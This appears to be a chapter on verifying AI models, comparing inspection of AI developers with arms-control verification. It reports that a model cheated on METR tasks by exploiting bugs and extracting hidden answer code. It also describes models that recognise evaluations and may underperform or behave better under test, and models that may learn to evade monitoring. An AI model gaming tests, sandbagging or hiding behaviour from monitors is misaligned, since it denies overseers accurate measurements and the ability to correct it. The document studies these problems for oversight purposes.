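Readers may be too trusting even when all the other assumptions hold. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory, with participants playing for cash (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021).

In each round, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or withhold it, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. If the unravelling argument were right, senders would show every number above 1, and receivers who saw nothing would guess 1.

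Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to guess, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback.

If senders withhold every 1 and 2, the missing numbers average 1.5. A receiver who guesses 3, the middle of the scale, is too high by 1.5 on average. Senders who expect that guess have good reason to withhold low numbers.

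A professional inspector should do better than a volunteer in a guessing game, but inspectors tend to lack feedback. They can read hundreds of declarations without ever learning what was left out. A VoxEU column on the economics of voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

### The arithmetic of a gap

An invented example can show how much an omission should change an inspector's mind. Of 1,000 developers, 20% are concealing something. Concealers omit a given item from their declarations 90% of the time, while honest developers omit it 30% of the time because they forgot it, never ran the test or had a legitimate secret to protect.

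The inspector then asks every developer that omitted the item about it. Of the honest developers, 90% answer, compared with 20% of the concealers.

| | Concealers | Honest developers | Probability of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 200 | 800 | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |
| Omitted the item | 180 | 240 | 180 ÷ 420 = 43% |
| Omitted it and did not answer | 144 | 24 | 144 ÷ 168 = 86% |
| Omitted it but answered | 36 | 216 | 36 ÷ 252 = 14% |

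The omission alone more than doubles the probability of concealment, yet most developers that omitted the item are honest. An inspector who treated the omission as proof would wrongly accuse 240 developers. The response to the follow-up request is stronger evidence because honest developers and concealers respond so differently.

The calculation is simpler with odds. At the start, the odds of concealment are 1 to 4. Concealers are three times as likely to omit the item (90% against 30%), so the omission raises the odds to 3 to 4. Concealers are also eight times as likely to then leave the question unanswered (80% against 10%), which raises the odds to 24 to 4, or 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

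If honest developers also often refuse, the inspector learns much less. The next table changes only how many of them do.

| Honest developers that do not answer | Probability of concealment after no answer | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 14% |
| 30% | 67% | 18% |
| 60% | 50% | 27% |
| 80% | 43% | 43% |

In the bottom row, honest developers refuse as often as concealers, so asking doesn't help the inspector work out who is concealing. This could happen if the inspector asked developers to do something no sensible company would do, such as send a full set of weapons-related test questions by ordinary email.

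The starting figure also matters. If only 5% of developers were concealing something, the omission would raise the probability to 14%, and a refusal to answer would raise it to 56%. Inspectors usually don't know the starting figure, so they should try several before relying on any result.

Adding up omissions is also risky. Two missing items would raise the probability from 20% to 69% if the omissions were independent. But if a company's lawyers remove everything about biology, both items will be missing for the same reason, and the second omission adds almost no evidence.

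### When to ask and when to draw an adverse inference

An inspector should ask about an omission whenever the answer could affect their conclusion, even if they don't suspect the developer of hiding anything. If honest developers and concealers omitted an item equally often, the omission wouldn't be evidence of concealment, but the missing result might still show that the model was dangerous.

If time is short, the best omissions to investigate first are those an honest party would have had little reason to make. The growth-media table that Iraq left out is a good example. Inspectors already had a copy, so neither ignorance nor secrecy could easily explain the omission.

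The inspector should draw an adverse inference from an omission only with good reason to think that an honest party in the same position would have answered. To have that reason, the inspector must know that the information exists, ask for it specifically, allow enough time to find it and offer a safe way to answer. If a developer will not publish its virology questions, for example, the inspector can propose showing them in confidence to an independent laboratory. Many honest developers that would refuse to publish should accept this offer. If it reduces honest refusals from 60% to 10%, a refusal raises the probability of concealment to 86% instead of 50%.

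The inspector also has to decide what counts as an answer. If any reply counts, concealers will soon learn to send one. If 70% of them send something vague, the probability that a developer who answers is concealing something rises from 14% to 37%, even though honest developers answer as often as before. An inspector should therefore count only replies that contain something to check, such as a dated log or the model's outputs.

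A good answer has to count in the developer's favour. An inspector who becomes more suspicious whether or not the developer answers has already made up their mind. In the main example, 60% of developers reply when asked, and the probability of concealment for them falls from 43% to 14%. For the 40% who don't reply, it rises to 86%. The weighted average is still 43%.

The 86% is the probability that the developer is concealing something, which might be a dangerous virology score or an embarrassing shortcut in the testing, so the inspector cannot infer from it what Heron 3 can do. One in seven of the developers that did not answer is honest. A probability of 86% easily justifies testing the model, but it would be a poor basis for announcing that the model can design viruses. Whether it justifies a penalty depends on the legal duty to disclose.

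Extreme scepticism of Milgrom's kind is therefore reasonable only when the inspector has ruled out most of the innocent explanations. Even the missing growth-media table did not prove that Iraq had any anthrax left.

### Why a fixed template helps

If developers choose their own headings, a reader may never notice that virology is missing. In a fixed template, the omission shows up as a blank. The template also leaves honest developers fewer excuses for it, since they can no longer say they forgot the item or didn't know anyone wanted it.

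If a template reduced honest omissions from 30% to 5% while concealers still omitted the item 90% of the time, only 40 honest developers would leave it blank, along with 180 concealers. The blank alone would raise the probability of concealment to 82%, nearly the level reached without the template after a follow-up question also went unanswered. If the response rates to that question stayed the same, an unanswered question would now raise the probability to 97%.

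A company that is concealing something might respond by filling in the blank with a false statement. That would remove the omission, but it would give the inspector a claim to test, and in many settings a false statement is riskier than silence.

The template should therefore offer more choices than a score or an empty box. A developer could mark an item "not tested", "tested, result withheld" or "not applicable", and give a reason. Each of these is a claim that could be false. "Not tested" removes the uncertainty that protects silent developers in Dye's model, if the inspector can check it against the computing records. With "tested, result withheld", the inspector at least knows there is a result to request.

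The experiment also suggests that whoever publishes the completed template should print "no answer" in the empty boxes and never delete the rows, since many readers do not think hard enough about missing information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* similarly puts the same questions to every company so that readers can see which ones each company left unanswered. It also reports that some companies disclosed more as a result, including about how they protect their models from theft.

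A template can expose an omission only if its drafters thought to list the missing item. If they had listed chemistry and cybersecurity but forgotten virology, Heron 3's developer could have filled in every box truthfully without mentioning it.

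## How inspecting software differs from inspecting a site

If Heron 3's developer marks virology "not tested", an inspector may want to test the model directly. An inspector at a nuclear site would do the equivalent by going to the building, finding the material and measuring it. But Heron 3 is essentially a file of *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds. The developer can keep copies of that file in several places at once, and measuring the file's size would not show what the model can do in virology.

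Software is easier to inspect in some ways. Inspectors can copy a model exactly and test the copies thousands of times, which nobody can do with a missile.

| Property | At a physical site | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A uranium store has an address, and inspectors can seal its doors | A developer can keep identical copies of Heron 3 in five countries |
| Quantity | Uranium that leaves a store is missing from it | Someone who copies Heron 3 leaves the original intact |
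| Traces | A swab can pick up uranium long after work has stopped | A deleted model may leave nothing in the building |
| Alteration | Extracting plutonium from used fuel takes a reprocessing plant | Extra training on a small number of chips can add a skill |
| Identity | A neutron reading can tell one type of missile from another | Two versions of a model can look alike to a customer and answer differently |
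| Measurement | A drum of uranium weighs the same on any accurate scale | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same set of games |
| Behaviour under test | Plutonium emits the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it | A model may recognise a test and respond differently |
| Repetition | Iraq used up a missile on every test flight | Thousands of tests leave a model unchanged |

### Location, quantity and traces

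Material accountancy depends on matter not duplicating itself. If 10 kg of plutonium leaves a store, inspectors can detect the loss by weighing what remains. Copying Heron 3 leaves the original intact, so inspectors can't detect the copy by checking for a loss.

Copying is also quick. Suppose Heron 3 has 100 billion weights and each takes up two bytes, so that the file is 200 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, sending it takes:

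> 200 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 160 seconds

The accounting for computing power described earlier would not detect the copying, because sending a file takes almost no chip time. The accounting could reveal the copy only if someone later ran it heavily on chips that the inspectors were monitoring.

Deletion is even harder to verify than copying. When Iraq said it had destroyed its bombs at Al Aziziya, it could at least dig up fragments for inspectors to count. A file leaves no fragments once its owner has overwritten the drive. The developer's logs might record the deletion, but its staff may be able to edit them. Even proof that the developer erased one copy wouldn't show that it had erased the others, and any surviving copy works as well as the original.

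Mittelsteadt (2021) discussed similar problems with AI in military equipment such as drones, in an earlier paper also called *AI Verification*. He said complexity, invisibility and secrecy make inspection difficult, and suggested managing these problems by inspecting only part of the machine. For example, to check that a human decides when a drone fires, inspectors would examine the part that releases the weapons and trace where its commands come from. They would leave the rest unexamined and assume that it might contain AI.

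Inspecting one part of an AI system while the rest stays closed is a sensible way to find out what the system controls, but it is much less useful for finding out what knowledge a model contains. A drone's designers can separate its weapons from its navigation, but Heron 3 has no separate virology component that its developer could show inspectors while keeping the rest closed.

### Telling two missiles apart

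The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It therefore banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, whose range was 10,500 km. Both travelled on trucks, and the SS-25 sat in a sealed canister. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20.

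Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, call the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles "externally identical". But according to The Moscow Times (2012), the SS-25 was slightly larger, so an SS-20 might have fitted inside one. Both missiles were made at the same factory in Votkinsk.

The negotiators found a difference that inspectors could measure through the canister. The SS-20 had three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 had one, so they emitted different patterns of fast neutrons. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists' website, describes the procedure:

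1. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured real SS-20s and SS-25s at two Soviet bases. Its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
2. At a converted base, inspectors measured the outside of each canister while the Soviets watched and recorded the same data.
3. If a reading differed from the benchmark by no more than 50%, the missile counted as permitted. If it differed by more, the Soviets had to open the canister.
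4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random for the Soviets to open.

The last step let the inspectors check the instrument itself, but it would have been a weak test without the readings. If one of a base's nine canisters held an SS-20, opening one at random would have found it only one time in nine.

*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that this was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the weapons' nuclear parts. The provision did not require the Soviets to reveal a warhead's design. A rough reading was enough for the inspectors because the two missiles differed physically in a way that mattered to the treaty, and both sides had agreed on what a genuine example of each looked like.

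Radiation can also help show that something is absent. For an experiment at Menzingen, Switzerland, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and its partners designed procedures to confirm that the items under inspection were not nuclear. The scenario was an agreement to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites at certain military bases. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) says the procedures included active-source measurements, which involve directing radiation at an object instead of just recording what it gives off.

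No comparable instrument can show that Heron 3 lacks a dangerous skill. Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no such method for detecting harms in advance. Researchers are developing methods to work out how models function internally, but Fujimoto and Benz think these are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

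One of Mittelsteadt's proposals may be the nearest thing to a neutron reading for software. Electronics give off faint radiation as they run, and a monitor attached to a drone after an inspection could record whether the pattern changed. Mittelsteadt cautioned that this needed more research. Even if the monitor worked perfectly, a changed pattern would suggest that someone had altered the program but would not show what the altered program could do.

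Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that about thirty American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk missile plant for 13 years under the INF Treaty and checked every truck that left. A missile is large enough for a guard at the gate to notice, but an AI model such as Heron 3 could leave a data centre over the same cables that carry its answers to customers.

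### A capability is a result under conditions

Physical inspectors sometimes have to judge capabilities too, such as a missile's range, which depends on conditions like the warhead's mass. But physics connects the range to things inspectors can measure. UNMOVIC's experts could work out from Iraq's design data that every version of the Al Samoud 2 could fly more than 150 km. Nobody can calculate Heron 3's virology score from its weights. The inspector has to give the model a task and observe the result, which depends on how they set the task.

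Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are the clearest recent example. ARC Prize treats them as measures of different things. The 62.7% score, from the standard harness, shows how Astra compares with other models when they all work through the same minimal interface. The 99.9% score shows how well Astra does with the memory features its own developer designed. Neither score is Astra's true amount of ability in the sense that a drum's contents have a true weight.

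More computing doesn't explain the gap, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000. More reasoning effort doesn't always raise the score either. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with effort set to "none" but 17.5% at "low".

Test conditions can determine whether a model appears to have an ability at all. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's own harness. An inspector who had seen only the leaderboard might have concluded that current models could not solve the later levels.

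ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize says these results reflect the model and its tools together. The human testers had no such tools, so their results and Astra's are not directly comparable.

The conditions an inspector should use depend on the purpose of the inspection. A customer needs to know how the model will perform in the product on sale. An inspector assessing danger needs to know the best result that someone determined to misuse the model could get, including with a harness the developer has never tried. The highest score so far is only a lower bound on that result.

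METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a different problem in June when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures task length by the time a skilled person would need. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

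The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure |

An invented example shows how one set of runs can produce such different figures. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the inspector discards the cheating runs. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so it would be below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure and above that under the other two methods.

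Each method has reasonable arguments for it. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure. A security official might count it as success, because the skill that Sol used to break into a test could help it break into other systems. Discarding the runs leaves open whether the model could have solved the task properly, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

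METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other test scores that OpenAI had given it, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. That seems reasonable, but it means the outside evaluator relied partly on the developer's own figures. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so slightly different instructions might have changed all three estimates.

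### Matching the tested version to the one in use

A test of Heron 3 has limited value to customers who are using something else. A centre in Britain that examined equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei spent years on a version of this problem.

The centre opened in Banbury in 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned it, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and outside auditors checked its independence. Huawei gave the centre its source code, the text that programmers write. Before a phone network can run this code, other software has to *compile* it into a *binary*, the form a machine can execute.

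The centre therefore had to show that the equipment in use ran software built from the source code it had read. One way is to compile the source again and compare the result with the shipped binary. Small differences are acceptable if the engineers can explain them.

In 2018, the centre (HCSEC) completed 39 product evaluations and found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Yet the HCSEC Oversight Board, chaired by the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in its *Annual Report 2019* that it was still impossible to be confident that the source code the centre had examined was "precisely that used to build the binaries" in British networks. A version of one product, a broadband device, had passed the test for this match, but no British network could install it because it depended on other software versions that the networks did not have.

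The cause was mostly untidiness. Huawei's engineers compiled products on machines that contained remnants of earlier work. Some of their tools could produce different binaries from the same source. Components with apparently identical version numbers sometimes differed significantly. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe Chinese state interference caused the defects it found.

An inspector can have the source code, skilled staff and eight years to work, and still be unable to confirm that the software inspected is the software in use, even when there is no evidence of cheating. The problem was at least partly fixable. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded that eight product builds had met the standard during 2020, and that Huawei had promised to extend it to all the network products it sold in Britain from that December. It also found no overall improvement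 in the quality of Huawei's software that year. The Board had warned in 2019 that matching source to binary does not show whether the software is secure.

Part of the task is simpler with AI models because nobody needs to compile the weights again. An inspector with access to both files can check whether they are identical. But customers use a larger system, which usually includes hidden instructions, filters and tools as well as the weights, and the developer can change any of these overnight. Two customers using "Heron 3" in the same week may therefore get different behaviour from the same weights.

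METR tested Sol using the final version of the model and a "railfree" one, presumably with some safeguards removed. It used both through an API, which lets an evaluator send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. OpenAI also let METR read Sol's raw reasoning. But an evaluator working through an API does not hold the weights, so without further proof it has to trust the developer about which version it is testing.

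### When the tested object behaves differently under test

From 2009, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software designed to cheat emissions tests. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. The software detected the sequence and turned on the full emissions controls. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

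After some of the cars developed hardware faults, Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode, so in 2014 they added a check on the steering wheel's angle to help the software recognise a test. Volkswagen told regulators that the update was meant to fix durability and emissions problems. These details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

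Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in March 2014 by measuring exhaust from cars driven on ordinary roads. California's regulator then asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and tested cars itself. For more than 18 months, the company appeared to cooperate but evaded the questions, replying with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults.

The Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that it would start screening for such software, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Its settlement with Volkswagen also required the company to test in-use cars with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

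AI models may also recognise when they are being tested, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two ways this can mislead an inspector: a model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or act more cooperatively than it would in ordinary use. Researchers have observed both in experiments, although a model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour.

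Models often seem to recognize when they are being tested. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Newer models may differ, but an inspector can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognized a test.

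Volkswagen's engineers wrote their cheating software on purpose, so people knew about it and documents described it. An AI model, however, could learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Its developer could then declare a misleadingly low virology score in good faith, and interviews with every employee would uncover nothing. Nuclear inspectors worry about deception by the operator, but inspectors of an AI model also have to allow for misleading behaviour that the developer doesn't know about.

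Road tests are also harder to imitate with software. A car emits nitrogen oxides on every journey, so the researchers only had to drive it. Heron 3's ability to design viruses would show only if someone asked it to design one, which hardly any customer does, so watching ordinary use could miss it. The inspector would instead have to make the test look like ordinary use, which is difficult if the model is good at recognising tests.

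Sol's visible misbehaviour included cheating and concealing things. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported this behaviour, because that suggests OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

Nuclear inspectors would normally be pleased to find fewer anomalies. METR has good reason to be warier when it finds less misbehaviour, because models may just be getting better at evading the monitoring. But this means an honest developer could make its model better behaved and lose some of METR's confidence. Avoiding this problem requires better evidence about why the misbehaviour declined. METR says that checking whether models are just evading the monitoring better requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which tests before release do not provide.

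### What is easier to check in software

Examining a missile can destroy it, but inspectors can retrain a copy of Heron 3, strip out its safeguards or deliberately break it and still have the original. Ten laboratories can examine the same model on the same day. They can confirm that their copies are identical by comparing *hashes*, which are short codes computed from a file. If even one weight changes, so does the hash.

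Inspectors can also repeat a test far more often than in most physical inspections. Suppose Heron 3 gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, at random. The chance of seeing at least one such answer is:

> 100 attempts: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%
>
> 3,000 attempts: 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

An inspector could test software 3,000 times over a weekend, whereas UNMOVIC had only 13 Al Samoud missile flights beyond the permitted range as evidence and had to rely on Iraq for the figures.

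Asking more questions also narrows the margin of error, to about 1 percentage point either way with 10,000 questions. Asking 200 questions 50 times each would help less, because the inspector would learn more only about those 200.

A model retains nothing from an earlier test unless someone gives it the record, so inspectors can return it to the same starting point and change one thing at a time. Inspectors of a physical site can rarely make such a clean comparison. With a model, they could ask virology questions in an obvious exam format, then ask the same questions in what look like emails from a scientist. A substantial difference in scores over many questions would be evidence that the format affects the result.

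However, repeating a test removes only random error. If Heron 3 recognised every test and held back each time, we would learn no more about its real ability from 3,000 attempts than from 100. Volkswagen's cars could likewise have passed the laboratory test every day for years.

These advantages also depend on access. An inspector who has the weights can do all of this, but one who works through an API can do only what the developer permits. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle here than it was with missiles. An American inspector could measure an SS-25 without acquiring one, whereas the copy of the weights that would make inspection easy is also the complete product.

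### Data centres as sites

Models run on chips in buildings, which inspectors can treat much like other sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as possible with current technology. The main drawbacks of these inspections are that they take a lot of work and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing several methods from the IAEA. Inspectors could compare a data centre with its building plans to check for hidden rooms full of chips. They could install cameras that show whether they have been tampered with. To find undeclared data centres, they could use infrared images from satellites or aircraft, and ask suppliers of specialised components who has bought from them.

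All this would help inspectors establish where the chips are and whether anyone has moved them. Inspectors would still not know which model the chips are running, let alone what that model can do. One room could be running a translation service while an identical room, using the same amount of electricity, runs a program that searches for software flaws.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes handling a model more like physical material at a site. According to the paper, monitoring every use of a model would be very difficult, and the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few monitored places. Security at those places would have to withstand the developer's own staff, who have the best opportunity to remove a copy. The paper also recommends building AI data centres away from military bases and other data centres, so that inspectors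 can look around without seeing unrelated secrets.

If this worked, inspectors would regain some of what they have with uranium, where they have a list of places and a reason to believe it is complete. The arrangement would have to start before the model left those places, so it could not help if the developer had already published the weights or a thief had copied them.

### What 99 arms control mechanisms suggest

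In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, invited about 60 people to spend two days searching its database of arms control agreements for lessons for AI. The database contains 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance, from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. One team counted 33 treaties and two others counted 31 agreements. The teams' studies were quick and used a small dataset, but they are useful because people often base comparisons between AI and arms control on one or two famous treaties.

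Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that the number of parties to an agreement strongly predicts who inspects. In two-party agreements, the states inspect each other in 95% of mechanisms. In agreements with more parties, an international body inspects in 47% of mechanisms, about ten times the two-party rate. The researchers' explanation is that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to organise, and that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

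The dataset contains ten clauses that forbid interference with states' own surveillance, such as by satellite or by intercepting signals, and seven that forbid concealment. All 17 are in two-party agreements. The authors think an AI treaty with many members should include such protection, which would be new.

They also find that international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They therefore conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of things such as electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important facilities, and would also visit when something looked wrong.

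Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues add in *Who Watches?* that international bodies carry out nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, though they run only 21% of all mechanisms. They take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties are adversaries. In the near term, they would prioritize direct government oversight of AI laboratories while preparing for an international inspectorate.

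These counts describe how states designed their inspections but don't show which designs caught violations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. They therefore propose letting unusual patterns of computing trigger inspections automatically. No state would then have to make an accusation, but the trigger would need careful setting, because idle chips and broken meters can also produce unusual patterns. The monitoring network would also be better at verifying limits on computing than claims about capabilities, because electricity meters can't confirm a model's virology score.

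In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was. START I, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at about 59, compared with 54 for the INF Treaty and 19 for the Biological Weapons Convention. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which the researchers attribute mainly to politics. They chose the score's weights themselves, so the order matters more than the exact figures.

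For AI, they expect reporting duties and inspections triggered by particular events to be more feasible than deep access to systems or training data. They may be right politically, but the cases of Huawei and METR suggest that inspectors need deep access to answer the hardest questions, such as whether the tested model is the one in use and whether it has learned to evade monitoring.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also give three limits to the analogy between arms control and AI:

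- **Dual use.** Sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors therefore have to ask whether a capability is dangerous, where a chemical inspector can often ask whether a substance is present.
- **Staff.** Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to the authors, and senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
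- **Speed.** The procedures that came with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 largely still work, but AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months.

Dual use is a difference of degree, since chlorine and biological laboratories also have both peaceful and military uses. But inspectors have struggled with those cases, so these examples support the authors' concern more than they weaken it. The pay gap is in principle the easiest of the three differences to close, because governments could pay more.

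The speed of AI progress affects the measuring instruments as well as the rules. A scale that could weigh uranium in 1997 can still weigh it today, but METR's set of tasks could no longer measure Sol reliably under one way of counting its results. Before METR can inspect a more capable model, it will probably need longer tasks and people to spend days or weeks finding out how long those tasks take.

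## What AI developers declare and what they leave out

Before testing a model, an inspector will usually read what the developer has declared about it, most of which is in the system card. Until recently, developers could choose whether to publish one. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model became available. California and the European Union now require some disclosure, but they mostly let developers choose the tests. Public reports still often lack the details an inspector would need to repeat a test.

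### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and respond to them. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

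Some information goes only to California's state government. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their own models, by default every three months. They also have to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

SB 53 does not specify which tests a developer must run or which score counts as dangerous. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law leaves AI companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, because they have much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. That seems a reasonable start in a fast-changing field, but a developer can write an accurate summary that gives an inspector very little to test. Ziosi lists the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California faces as it implements the law. New York and Illinois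 have taken up similar frameworks, so those choices will probably matter outside California too.

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories give the European AI Office a detailed report on each of these models, normally by the time they put it on the market. The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents the developer from picking the most flattering answers. Signatories publish only summaries of these reports, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

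Developers have also made promises that no law enforces. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to be open about how they manage severe risks, with exceptions for dangerous and commercially sensitive information. All three arrangements let developers withhold some information from the public.

| Arrangement | What a developer may keep from the public | Who can see it anyway |
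|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Whatever it must remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Nobody automatically, but the developer has to keep the full text for five years |
| EU Code of Practice | Details that would weaken safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information | The AI Office |
| Seoul commitments | Information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets if the harm from revealing them outweighs the benefit to society | Trusted parties such as the company's home government, "as appropriate" |

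SB 53 requires a developer that redacts something to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away. An inspector then knows what to ask for.

### How complete the public reports are

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of reporting gaps. It collected about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations, and checked whether each record included the basic settings needed to repeat the test. These settings include the prompt wording, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

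At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Where developers and third parties had both reported the same thing, third parties had filled in 16.6% of the fields and developers none.

Results were also rarely checked. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Some of these differences may be errors and others may come from different settings, but readers cannot tell which without the settings.

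These figures probably make developers look somewhat worse than they are. Reuel and colleagues drew on existing databases, so a blank field might mean that the developer reported the setting in a PDF and nobody copied it into the database. The study also covers thousands of models and benchmarks, few of which relate to catastrophic risk. Still, such copying errors would have to be remarkably common to explain a figure of 96.5%.

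The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the two years are not directly comparable because the index changed some of its questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were least open about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release.

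McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to cover tests for dangerous capabilities, which neither study was about. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM asks developers to explain how a test of chemical or biological capabilities relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to elicit the capability, how the model and comparable humans performed, and how the results led to a conclusion. It also includes a three-page template.

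Reuel and colleagues doubt that developers will fill in templates like this. They point out that similar forms have not caught on, partly because completing them duplicates the work of writing a system card. They instead propose software that extracts the information from existing records and shows what is missing. This would take less work, but the software can only gather what somebody has already published. If a developer never wrote down how hard it tried to elicit a skill, the software will show a blank and the inspector will still have to ask the developer.

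### What developers tend to leave out

Test settings are the easiest omission to fix, because a developer already needs them to run the test. Elicitation effort is harder to report. A developer can state how many attempts a model had, but it is less obvious how to describe the weeks its engineers spent finding prompts and tools that worked. Knowing which prompts and tools work can make a large difference to an outside test. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, the company's coding harness (METR, 2026).

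Developers also leave out tests that failed or proved nothing, and this is hard to detect because readers rarely know how many tests were run. In 2026, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after its models were involved in three security incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of U.S. Rep. Casar of Texas (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents.

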